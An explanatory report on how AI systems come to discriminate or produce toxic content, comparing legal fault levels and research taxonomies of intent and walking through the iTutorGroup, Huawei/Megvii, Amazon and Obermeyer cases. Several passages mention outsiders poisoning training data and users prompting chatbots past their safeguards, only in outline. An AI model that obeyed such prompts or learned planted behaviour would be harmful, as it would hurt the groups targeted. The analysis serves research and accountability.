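# Deliberate and accidental discrimination and toxicity in AI systems

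## What discrimination, toxicity and intent mean here

An AI system discriminates when it treats people worse, produces worse outcomes for them or portrays them in a demeaning way, either because of a protected characteristic or in a pattern that follows one. Protected characteristics are traits on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability. Toxicity is hateful, abusive, threatening or sexually degrading content that an AI system produces. Both can occur whether or not anyone intended them.

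Two hiring systems illustrate the difference between deliberate and accidental discrimination. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC (2023) alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. HR Dive reported that iTutorGroup denied the allegations when it settled. If the EEOC was right, someone chose those ages and wrote them into the software. By contrast, nobody wrote a rule about women into Amazon's experimental résumé-scoring tool. Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that the company trained the tool on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and that it came to mark down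 résumés containing the word "women's".

### How a harm gets into a model

Four groups of people can introduce a harm. The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it into use, and the user types into it or receives its decisions. An outsider has no role in the system but can tamper with what goes into it.

A decision model turns facts about a case, such as a job application, into a score. The developer first picks a target, the outcome that the model should predict. In hiring, the target might be "a recruiter invited this person to interview" or "this person was still in the job, with good reviews, two years later". The developer then gathers training data, which consists of past cases whose outcome is on record. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions for those cases are as close as possible to what happened. Finally, someone, often the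 deployer, sets the score that an applicant needs to pass.

This procedure does not separate merit from prejudice. Suppose that a firm's recruiters used to interview 40% of qualified men and 20% of equally qualified women. A model that predicts the recruiters' choices well will score women lower, and the better it predicts, the more closely it will reproduce the gap. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data may not remove the gap, because other inputs can act as proxies. A proxy is a permitted input, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected characteristic. One of Dastin's sources said that Amazon's tool favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman concluded that a tool which looks for résumés like those in its training data is "virtually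 guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce. This is persuasive when the target is resemblance to past hires but less so when it is later job performance, though performance reviews can be prejudiced too.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, predicts the next piece of a text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. That writing includes slurs and stereotypes, so the model gets better at predicting those too. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, such as sample answers and people's ratings of answers, to shape how the model behaves. It can make abuse much less likely without removing everything the model picked up in pretraining. Once the model is in service, its answers are influenced by both the user's prompt and the system prompt, the standing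 instructions that a developer or deployer provides before any user writes.

| Stage | Who controls it | A deliberate harm | An unknowing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Developer, sometimes deployer | Picks an outcome because it screens out a group | Picks "resembles past hires" as a convenient stand-in for "good at the job" |
| Training data | Developer, plus anyone whose text or records end up in it | An outsider poisons the data, tampering with it so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not choose | Developer collects records of past bias, or web text full of abuse |
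| Inputs and cut-offs | Developer and deployer | Enters an age limit, or uses postcodes as cover for race | Uses postcodes for a business reason and never checks who lives there |
| Fine-tuning | Developer, and the people who write and rate sample answers | Trains the model to insult a group | Raters mark down a dialect that sounds unprofessional to them |
| System prompt | Developer or deployer | Orders the chatbot to demean a religion | Asks for edgy humour and gets slurs |
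| User prompt | User | Asks for abuse, or coaxes the model past its refusals | Asks an ordinary question that brings out a stereotype |

A deployer who buys a finished tool usually controls only some of the inputs and cut-offs or, with a chatbot, the system prompt. An employer can therefore use a biased model on thousands of applicants without having contributed to the bias, and often without being able to detect it.

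### Three forms of harm, and how to measure a gap

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a public database of AI risks, groups discrimination and toxicity into one domain and divides it into three kinds of harm. Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation covers decisions, such as a loan refusal, and portrayals, such as an image generator drawing every criminal with dark skin. Exposure to toxic content covers abusive or harmful material that reaches users. Unequal performance across groups means a system is less accurate for some people than for others, as when speech recognition makes more errors with one accent than another.

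These categories overlap. A slur against an ethnic group is toxic and also demeans that group, and a system that makes more mistakes about one group will often treat that group worse. The repository's category of toxic content is broader than toxicity as defined above because it includes profanity, inflammatory political speech and advice on illegal acts. Any count based on that category will therefore include material unrelated to hatred or abuse.

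Unequal decisions are the easiest of these harms to quantify. In a hypothetical example, a tool screens 300 applicants from two groups, and 60% of each group could do the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Selected | 100 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |
| Able to do the job | 120 | 60 |
| Able, and selected | 96 | 24 |
| Able, but rejected | 24 (20% of the able) | 36 (60% of the able) |

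The selection-rate gap is the difference between the two rates, 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points. The ratio of selection rates is the lower rate divided by the higher, 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, so a member of group B has six-tenths of the chance that a member of group A has. A small gap is hard to interpret without knowing the rates themselves, because the ratio may be low or close to 1. If the tool selected only 5% of group A and 3% of group B, the gap would shrink to 2 points but the ratio would still be 0.6. With rates of 98% and 96%, the gap would also be 2 points, but the ratio would be 0.98, which is close to equality.

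A tool can select two groups at the same rate and still be less accurate for one of them. This tool turns away 20% of the capable people in group A and 60% in group B. The deployer could close the selection-rate gap by drawing 50 members of group B by lot, but would still turn away about half of that group's capable applicants.

The figures in the table don't show whether the disparity was intended. The same numbers could come from a line of code that subtracts points from group B or from a model trained on skewed records.

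### Four levels of fault, and whose fault

Criminal law has a finer scale than "deliberate" and "accidental". The usual American version comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal statutes. One could apply it to a company whose résumé tool ranks women below equally qualified men.

- Purpose: the company wants fewer women and picks the tool for that reason. The harm is its "conscious object".
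- Knowledge: the company only wants cheap screening, but its own tests have made it practically certain that the tool will rank women lower, and it runs the tool anyway.
- Recklessness: the company is aware of a substantial risk that the tool does this, has no good justification for taking the risk, and goes ahead.
- Negligence: the risk never crosses anyone's mind, although it should have.

The Code requires a "gross deviation" from proper conduct for both recklessness and negligence, so ordinary carelessness falls below all four levels. So does harm that no reasonable developer could have foreseen, which is purely accidental. Most discrimination suits are civil and follow different tests, so this report uses the four levels as vocabulary, not to predict who would win in court.

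A company that learns of a harm and leaves it in place is a hard case, because it has knowledge without purpose. Under the Code, "intentionally" means "purposely", so the company does not intend the harm. But *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the MIT database, calls a risk intentional when it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and the company expects the harm. The same conduct can count as intentional under one definition and not the other, which is a reason to name the level of fault wherever the evidence allows it.

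Under the Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. By this rule, a firm that strongly suspects its tool is biased and cancels the audit to avoid finding out would count as knowing about the bias.

Whether an output is intentional also depends on whose intent is being considered. The Code's "person" can be a corporation as well as a human being, so the term can cover AI companies, but knowledge may be divided within a company. One engineer may have seen the bad test result while the manager who approved the launch had not. Different people can also have different levels of intent for the same output. When a user coaxes a chatbot into writing a racist joke, the joke is deliberate for the user and may be accidental for the developer, who trained the model to refuse. If a deployer's system prompt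 orders the chatbot to mock a religion and a user innocently asks about a holiday, the mockery is deliberate for the deployer and accidental for the user. When an outsider poisons the training data, that outsider may be the only person who wanted the result.

### What depends on the answer

US law reflects this distinction in two kinds of claim. Disparate impact is a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more without adequate justification, whatever the intent. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, but it does not require hostility. An employer that turns away older tutors because it thinks students prefer young ones is still deciding by age. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* record classes the age cut-off as disparate treatment. Direct discrimination, the nearest European term to disparate treatment,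 does not require a motive to discriminate.

Proving intent affects how much money a worker can recover. Under *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the part of the US Code that contains the main civil rights statutes, a worker who proves intentional discrimination by race, sex, religion or disability can recover compensatory damages. The worker can also recover punitive damages if a private employer acted with malice or "reckless indifference" to the worker's rights. Most of this money is capped, at limits that rise from $50,000 per person at small employers to $300,000 at those with more than 500 staff. Congress excluded both kinds of damages from disparate-impact cases, which leaves remedies such as back pay. Age discrimination falls under a separate statute.

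The repair also differs. An employer can quickly delete an age cut-off. Amazon's engineers edited their programs to ignore the terms they had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still sort candidates unfairly in other ways.

Whether an employer is liable for unintended bias is now in dispute. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a hiring requirement that shuts out one group and has no real connection to the job is unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. On June 9, 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took a much narrower view of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute. It concluded that disparate-impact liability reaches only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Its main argument is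 that employers who fear liability for unequal numbers will start making decisions by race to even out the numbers, which is itself discrimination.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, disagrees in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact, so an employer need not balance its numbers if its test is job-related and no less discriminatory alternative exists. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson likewise argue that the government has mischaracterised how the standard of proof works, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

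The disagreement matters for AI because a learned bias like that of Amazon's tool does not come from anyone's wish to discriminate. The narrower view would exclude many such cases from liability, though perhaps not all. The Office of Legal Counsel still allows liability for "irrational or arbitrary practices", and marking down a résumé for mentioning a women's chess club may well be one. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) points out that the opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. Workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law.

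The Code orders its levels from most to least culpable, so hurting someone purposely is worse than hurting them recklessly or negligently, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. Antill notes in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* that many philosophers and criminal-law theorists instead judge blame by how well a person's reasoning responded to the reasons that mattered. On that view, a developer who never considered disabled users might deserve more blame than the word "negligence" suggests.

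## How researchers classify the causes

Most researchers who classify bias in computer systems start with the point at which the bias entered, rather than with levels of fault, which describe what a person knew or wanted. Others have since added intent as a separate category, but they define it differently, so the same system's bias can count as intentional under one definition and unintentional under another.

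### Schemes that trace where a bias comes from

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They sorted such biases by origin.

- Pre-existing bias comes from attitudes or institutions older than the system. If a bank's loan officers have always distrusted one district and a programmer turns their rules of thumb into software, the software inherits the distrust.
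- Technical bias comes from the limits of the machine, or from the way a designer turned a human matter into code. Flight-booking terminals could show only a few flights at a time, so a ranking rule that kept putting one airline's flights on later screens cost that airline business.
- Emergent bias appears after release, when the users or the society differ from what the designer assumed. A cash machine with long written instructions works well until a bank installs it in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read.

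Pre-existing bias includes prejudice that designers build in, whether or not they mean to, so this classification does not separate causes by intent. The categories also overlap in models that learn from data. Suppose a model gives people from one postcode lower scores because residents have tended to leave jobs early, and they left early because the buses are bad. The pattern is pre-existing, but it affects the scores through a technical choice, the use of postcodes.

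*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) dealt directly with learned models. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already presented the argument to the EEOC, following the steps an employer takes to build such a model.

- Target: each way of measuring a "good employee" falls differently on different groups. If the employer settles on "rarely absent", people with chronic illnesses will score badly even in jobs they do well.
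- Labels: if an employer consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions can learn to reject them too.
- Data collection: some groups barely appear in the records. If only a few older employees excel at a job, and their backgrounds differ from those of their younger colleagues, the model will mostly learn what success looks like among the young.
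- Feature choice: the inputs may be too coarse to pick out the good candidates in some groups. Employers who rely on a college's reputation overlook capable people who went elsewhere, and finer information costs money.
- Proxies: Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Evolv knew that distance could track race, because housing is segregated, and dropped it. Other companies used the same information.

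Barocas and Selbst distinguish models that are "not good enough" from models that are "too good". Sparse data and inputs that lack detail cause a model to make errors about people, so a more careful developer could make it both fairer and more accurate. Prejudiced labels also cause errors, but these are harder to catch, because the developer has no unprejudiced records to check against and the model will still do well on the usual tests. A proxy for race or sex, however, can make predictions more accurate. For example, people with long commutes may quit sooner. Someone then has to decide whether the better prediction justifies excluding people, and Barocas and Selbst concede that there is no obvious point at which a correlation with race or sex becomes too strong to accept.

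Researchers also describe masking, in which an employer deliberately looks for innocuous inputs that track a protected characteristic and uses them to make hiring decisions. Someone could exploit the other mechanisms deliberately too, for example by gathering an unrepresentative sample or choosing a prediction target because of whom it will screen out. The finished model may look the same as one that discriminates by accident.

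Barocas and Selbst thought masking deserved less attention than unintentional discrimination. They argued that job discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer would gain little from such "complex and costly" methods. The claim that they are costly is out of date, since a recruiter can now tell a chatbot to discriminate in a few seconds. The rest of the argument still partly holds, because a prejudiced employer can also reject people by hand.

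Harini Suresh and John Guttag divided the process more finely in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021), naming seven sources of harm.

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data describe the world accurately, but the world is unequal | A model links "nurse" with women because most nurses are women |
| Representation bias | The data contain too few examples of some groups | A model that has seen mostly American and European photographs fails to recognise an Indian wedding |
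| Measurement bias | The recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the real one, or a worse one for some groups | A developer uses arrests to measure crime, although police patrol some districts more heavily |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | A diabetes model reads a blood marker the same way for everyone, although its typical level varies between ethnic groups |
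| Learning bias | The training method widens a gap | An engineer shrinks a model to fit on a phone, and it loses most accuracy on the rarest cases |
| Evaluation bias | The test set is unrepresentative | A face-analysis system passes a test made up mostly of light-skinned faces, which hides its errors on darker ones |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something it was not built to do | A judge sets the length of a sentence with a tool meant to predict reoffending |

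This is the most useful of these schemes for an engineer, because different sources of bias need different fixes. More data will help with representation bias but will do little for aggregation bias if the developer still fits a single model to everyone. However, the framework has no category for deliberate harm. If an outsider plants false records in the training data, an engineer using the framework would probably diagnose measurement bias and look for an accidental recording error.

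Classifying the risks of language models requires other categories, because much of the harm is in what the models write. In *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), Laura Weidinger and colleagues list four risks under discrimination, hate speech and exclusion. A model may repeat stereotypes, for instance by ending a story about a Muslim character with a bombing. It may produce slurs and insults learned in pretraining. It may treat one way of living as the norm, for instance by defining a family as a married man and woman with their biological children. It may also work less well in languages that are scarce in its training data, so that a Javanese speaker gets worse answers than an English speaker.

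Weidinger and colleagues put deliberate harm in a separate area, malicious uses, which covers disinformation, fraud, harmful code and surveillance. A user's request for a thousand racist comments doesn't fit neatly into either that area or the one covering hate speech, because the output is hate speech but its main cause is that the user wanted it.

Slattery and colleagues built the subject domains of the MIT repository by extending this scheme, and faced the same difficulty. They placed each risk in the single most relevant category. They put the use of AI to create humiliating or sexual images of someone under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, part of the domain for malicious actors. Anyone who searches only the discrimination and toxicity domain for deliberate abuse will therefore miss some of it.

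### Schemes that code intent

Slattery and colleagues based their classification of causes on Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Yampolskiy combined timing, before or after deployment, with four kinds of cause: people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, the environment, and the AI system itself. For example, a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain is acting on purpose after deployment. Slattery and colleagues split this scheme into three questions, each with "other" as an answer for mixed or unclear cases.

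- Entity: did a human's decision or action cause the risk, or an AI system's?
- Intent: was the outcome expected (intentional) or not (unintentional)? Their example of an intentional risk is a system that someone programs to exhibit bias. Their example of an unintentional one is a system that develops biases because its training data are incomplete.
- Timing: did the risk arise before end users had the product, or after?

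The coders worked from documents about AI risk and recorded each risk as it was presented, without inferring intent. "Intentional" in this database therefore describes how a document presented a risk. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, applies the same definitions to real events. According to its *MIT* page, an automated process assigned the codes for those events.

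The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote different definitions for the AI Incident Database. Under its original definitions, on the database's *CSETv0* page, an incident is "deliberate or expected" if the system probably acted "more or less as expected" from the viewpoint of at least one person or organisation responsible for it. It is an accident if the harm probably arose because the system acted unexpectedly, and "unclear" if the evidence is thin or contradictory. The responsible parties are those with operational control of the system or control over whoever operated it.

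CSET later replaced this with a narrower test. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page tells coders to judge whether someone intentionally developed or deployed the AI to cause the harm. If so, they also note whether the reported harm was the planned one or a different one.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, combined intent with mechanism. Hoffmann, a researcher at CSET, studied incidents from the database and derived six routes to harm, three of them intentional:

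- Harm by design: a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude images of real people.
- Misuse: a user turns a system to harm against its developer's wishes. Trolls reported posts by minority creators en masse so that TikTok's moderation software would remove them.
- Attack: someone exploits a weakness in the system, for instance with a prompt written to get a chatbot past its safeguards.

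The unintentional routes are these:

- AI failure: the system makes errors or gives biased results. LinkedIn's search tool apparently favoured men's profiles over women's.
- Failure of human oversight: people who should catch the errors let them through. Voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test for UK immigrants as suspicious. Reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas on the strength of the results.
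- Integration harm: the system works as planned, but does damage in its setting. Starbucks used scheduling software to match staff to expected customers, which left workers with erratic hours and pay.

Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle. Outsiders can rarely see how a company reached a decision, so Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

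### One postcode, five versions

A hypothetical hiring tool shows how much these definitions differ. It scores warehouse applicants on how long they are likely to stay. It passes 50% of applicants from the north of a city and 20% of those from the south, whatever their race. The south is home to 70% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white applicants.

Black applicants: (0.3 × 50%) + (0.7 × 20%) = 29% pass

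White applicants: (0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 44% pass

The selection-rate gap is 15 percentage points, although the screener is never given anyone's race. The gap equals the difference between the two groups' shares living in the south (0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5) multiplied by the difference between the two areas' pass rates (30 points). It therefore grows if the city becomes more segregated or if the screener gives postcodes more weight, and it disappears only if one of the two differences is zero.

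The same figures could come from any of these five histories.

- Unnoticed proxy: the employer's own developers include postcode because it helps to predict who will quit. Nobody checks the results by race.
- Proxy kept after an audit: the employer finds the 15-point gap. Its managers regret it, but staff turnover is expensive, so they keep using postcode.
- Proxy chosen to exclude: a manager who wants fewer Black staff has the developers build postcode into the screener and tells everyone that the reason is commuting time. This is masking.
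- Poisoned model: an outsider slips false records into the training data, in which people from the south quit within days. The employer suspects nothing.
- Recruiter's instruction: the screener is a chatbot that normally ignores addresses. A recruiter who does not want Black colleagues tells it to mark down people from the south, against company policy.

The codes below apply each scheme's definitions on the assumption that the coder knows all of these facts.

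| Version | MIT: entity, intent, timing | CSET, original test | CSET, later test: built or deployed to harm? | Hoffmann's mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed proxy | AI or human, unintentional, before deployment | Accident, or "deliberate or expected" on a literal reading | No | AI failure or integration harm (unintentional) |
| Proxy kept after an audit | Human, intentional, after deployment | Deliberate or expected | No | Integration harm (unintentional) |
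| Proxy chosen to exclude | Human, intentional, before deployment | Deliberate or expected | Yes | Harm by design (intentional) |
| Poisoned model | Human, intentional, before deployment | Accident | No | Attack (intentional) |
| Recruiter's instruction | Human, intentional, after deployment | Deliberate or expected | No | Misuse (intentional) |

The schemes classify the proxy kept after an audit differently because MIT's definition and CSET's original one depend on what the employer expected, while CSET's later test and Hoffmann's categories depend on the screener's purpose. The first two definitions don't require ill will, so the managers' regret about the gap doesn't change the codes. Hoffmann's code is less certain than the table suggests. A coder could treat the decision to carry on after the audit as evidence of intent and choose harm by design, and Hoffmann says such edge cases are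 hard to separate from integration harm.

The wording of CSET's original test makes the unnoticed proxy hard to classify, because the test depends on whether the system acted as expected. The developers put postcode in and expected the screener to use it, so on a literal reading the system did what they expected, and an employer with no idea that its tool discriminates falls into the same category as one that planned it. Yet nobody expected the screener to pass fewer Black applicants, and a coder considering that result would call it an accident. MIT's definition avoids this problem because it concerns the outcome. But MIT's entity code is ambiguous here, since Slattery and colleagues attribute a poor choice of training data to humans and an AI system's own decisions to AI. Hoffmann's two candidate categories also overlap, because the screener gives biased results, which counts as a failure,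 while working as intended, which suggests integration harm.

The schemes classify the poisoned model differently because they differ on whose intent counts. The outsider wanted and expected the harm, so it is deliberate under MIT's code and Hoffmann's. Under CSET's original test, only the intent of the people responsible for the system counts. The outsider never had operational control of it, and the employer didn't expect the harm, so the incident is an accident. CSET's later test also gives "no", because the people who built and deployed the screener meant it to pick good workers.

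CSET's later test classifies the recruiter's instruction differently from the other tests because its definition concerns whether the system "was designed to do harm", and this one was not. However, the test's question also mentions deployment, so a coder who thinks the recruiter deployed the chatbot could answer "yes". CSET's original test gives "deliberate or expected" because the recruiter operates the system on the employer's behalf. If a member of the public had typed the same instruction, that code might change to "accident". If the recruiter only wanted short commutes and never thought about race, the case would become "unintentional" under MIT's definition, but CSET's original code could stay the same because the chatbot still did what the recruiter expected.

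MIT's timing codes also depend on which event the coder treats as the cause. The screener learned to use postcode before deployment in both the unnoticed and the audited versions. The table puts the audited version after deployment because the managers decided to keep the proxy then, but a coder who focused on training would put it before.

All the schemes classify the proxy chosen to exclude people as deliberate, but only because the coder has been told the manager's motive. A real coder would usually have a news report in which the company cites commuting. Slattery and colleagues' rule is to code a case as the source presents it, which here would give "unintentional". Hoffmann's default for doubtful cases would give the same result, and CSET's original test would probably give "unclear" or "accident". Successful masking therefore causes deliberate discrimination to be classified as accidental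 or unclear. No scheme corrects for this, so any count of deliberate cases may be too low.

### Whether intent is worth classifying

Some researchers would regard most of this effort to classify causes by intent as misplaced. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that much inequality at work comes from unconscious bias, entrenched routines and the lasting economic effects of earlier discrimination. They said that discrimination by a learned model is "almost always an emergent property" of the process and not a programmer's conscious choice. In their article, they concluded that a solution would take more than efforts to stamp out prejudice. If they are right, a scheme based on intent puts most of the causes that matter into a single "unintentional" category and makes finer distinctions only among the few deliberate cases. It may also lead employers to believe that they need only avoid discriminating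 on purpose.

Barocas and Selbst point out that employers can change the conditions that make some workers more likely to succeed or stay, for example by offering training or making the workplace more family-friendly. In the postcode example, the employer could run a bus from the south of the city. That might reduce turnover among workers who live there and remove the reason for using postcode, without anyone having to settle what the managers had been thinking.

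*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, makes a related criticism. It calls categories such as human or AI, intentional or unintentional, and before or after deployment incomplete and too broad, because they do not separate the algorithm, its developer and the organisation that adopted it. Its alternative sorts 13 types of incident by four stages of a system's life and records the cause and the responsible party. The criticism of breadth is fair, because the entity code for the unnoticed proxy is ambiguous. But the study also found that poor organisational decisions and failures to comply with the law caused many of the incidents. Although these causes are structural in one sense, they are also decisions people made, and it matters whether those people knew what would follow.

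Hoffmann answers the wider objection by arguing that the remedy depends on which actor intends harm. The postcode example supports this. Removing postcode would fix the unnoticed proxy, provided that no other input took its place. It would do little to stop the manager who wants fewer Black staff, because that manager could use applicants' schools or surnames instead. After a poisoning, the employer needs clean records and better security. To stop the recruiter, the employer needs a log of instructions and someone to read it. All of these cases have the same 15-point gap, and a purely structural diagnosis would not distinguish between them.

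A purely structural scheme also cannot capture the effect of the audit. The audit leaves the city, the training data and the model unchanged, but afterwards the employer is choosing to keep a gap it had previously produced unknowingly.

The objection is still right that two categories are too few, and it is right about priorities if most of the harm is unintended. But neither point is a reason to stop recording intent. Researchers could record the mechanism, the party and that party's level of fault separately. For the proxy kept after an audit, the mechanism would be residential segregation affecting the score through postcode, the party would be the employer, and the level of fault would be knowledge. None of the four sets of codes in the table includes all three.

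## Documented cases of discriminatory decisions

In real cases, investigators have to infer people's motives from code, company documents, training data and what those involved say afterwards. Five well-documented cases range from deliberately written rules to unintended patterns, with a Dutch welfare scandal in between.

### iTutorGroup's age limits

*EEOC Sues iTutorGroup for Age Discrimination* (EEOC, 2022) alleges that in 2020 iTutorGroup programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that it turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. The alleged rule also treated women aged 55 to 59 worse than men of the same age.

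The complaint describes an applicant who in effect ran a paired test, with two applications that differed only in her date of birth. HR Dive reports that she gave her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. A single pair would prove little about a human recruiter, who might have changed their mind, but an instant rejection that disappears when the birth date changes is much stronger evidence of a fixed rule.

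iTutorGroup settled in 2023 for $365,000, or less than $1,825 for each person rejected. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States. If it starts again, it must interview the applicants it allegedly rejected for their age, and it may not ask applicants for their birth dates.

If the allegations are true, the discrimination was purposeful, because the only function of such a rule is to exclude people above a certain age. But iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled, so no court decided whether they were true.

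Whether this was an AI case is also debatable. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) treated it as one. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw wrote in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the EEOC had never itself sued over an employer's use of AI. The two accounts are compatible if "AI" means software that learns from data, since an age limit is ordinary code.

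### Face recognition that flags Uyghurs

Face-recognition software can match a face against a list of wanted people, and some products also estimate traits such as ethnicity. Chinese companies have reportedly used ethnicity estimates to pick out Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim ethnic group from north-western China that has faced heavy state repression.

The best-known evidence is a Huawei test report from January 2018. IPVM, a website that covers the video-surveillance industry, published it in *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020). Huawei supplied the cameras, servers and cloud platform for the test, and Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company, supplied the software. The report listed dozens of "basic functions" that Huawei had verified, including a "Uyghur alert", and Megvii's software passed the test for it.

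The report does not identify any victims, or any place where the police used the system. IPVM has separately identified a dozen Chinese police departments that deployed software for detecting Uyghur faces. Healy (2021) told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that government tenders specifically requiring such detection are common. Healy was presenting IPVM's research, so this evidence does not independently confirm IPVM's findings.

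Huawei had marked the report confidential but left it on its public European website, where anyone could find it through Google. Huawei deleted the report shortly after IPVM asked for comment. It said the report was "simply a test", that the system had "not seen real-world application" and that it supplied only general-purpose products. Megvii said its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called the story "purely slander".

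Huawei's reply is consistent with the document, because the company concedes that the test took place. Megvii's reply is hard to reconcile with a function called "Uyghur alert". Someone had to define the alert, name it after an ethnic group and check that it worked, so whoever specified it intended to single out Uyghurs. This differs from a bias that a model can learn without anyone requesting it. Huawei at least knew what the software could do, since it had verified the function. The document does not show whether this system harmed anyone.

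The publicity led the French footballer Antoine Griezmann to end his sponsorship deal with Huawei and the head of communications at Huawei Denmark to resign. Huawei later said that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group, and that it was investigating.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool discriminated against women without being instructed to. According to Dastin, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models learned to give little weight to skills that were common among technical applicants, such as writing various programming languages. A term that appears on almost every résumé doesn't help to tell applicants apart, but giving such terms little weight leaves more room for incidental signals to influence the result. The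 tool marked down résumés that included the word "women's" and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges.

It is unclear whether any woman was denied a job because of this. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

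Amazon discovered in 2015 that its experimental hiring tool was biased against women, about a year after work on it began. The public learned of this only in October 2018, when Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported it, citing five anonymous sources. Outsiders were never able to examine the models.

Until 2015, the record supports a finding of negligence at most, because the team apparently did not foresee what its models would learn from résumés that came mostly from men. From 2015, Amazon knew of the bias. It edited the programs, and by the start of 2017 it had disbanded the team. If recruiters were still consulting the recommendations during those two years, Amazon was knowingly running a risk, which would be recklessness unless it had a good justification. Dastin does not say when recruiters used the recommendations.

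Amazon's hiring tool was sexist, but it also recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. It is therefore a poor example of a company giving up a useful tool because it was sexist, though people often cite it as one. Amazon kept a much reduced version for tasks such as removing duplicate profiles, and one source said that a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity.

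### Health costs as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) investigated a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers widely used to choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm's main fault was its choice of target. The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much their care would cost.

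It worked in three steps:

- The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next.
- The hospital ranked patients by score. It automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme.
- It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

Cost is a poor measure of need when some people have less access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white people in the United States are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick members of racial minorities, and so have higher medical costs. Suppose two patients have the same five chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year to treat, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $8,000. An algorithm that used predicted cost to measure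 need would rank the first patient as needing more help, even if it predicted both costs perfectly.

Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The first three columns of the table give their averages, and the last gives the ratio of the Black patients' average to the white patients'.

| Yearly average | White patients | Black patients | Ratio |
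|---|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 | 0.87 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1.84 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 | 1.12 |
| Algorithm's score (percentile) | 50 | 52 | 1.04 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. The algorithm was biased against Black patients, who had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. The average scores alone could suggest that the algorithm favoured Black patients, because theirs was slightly higher.

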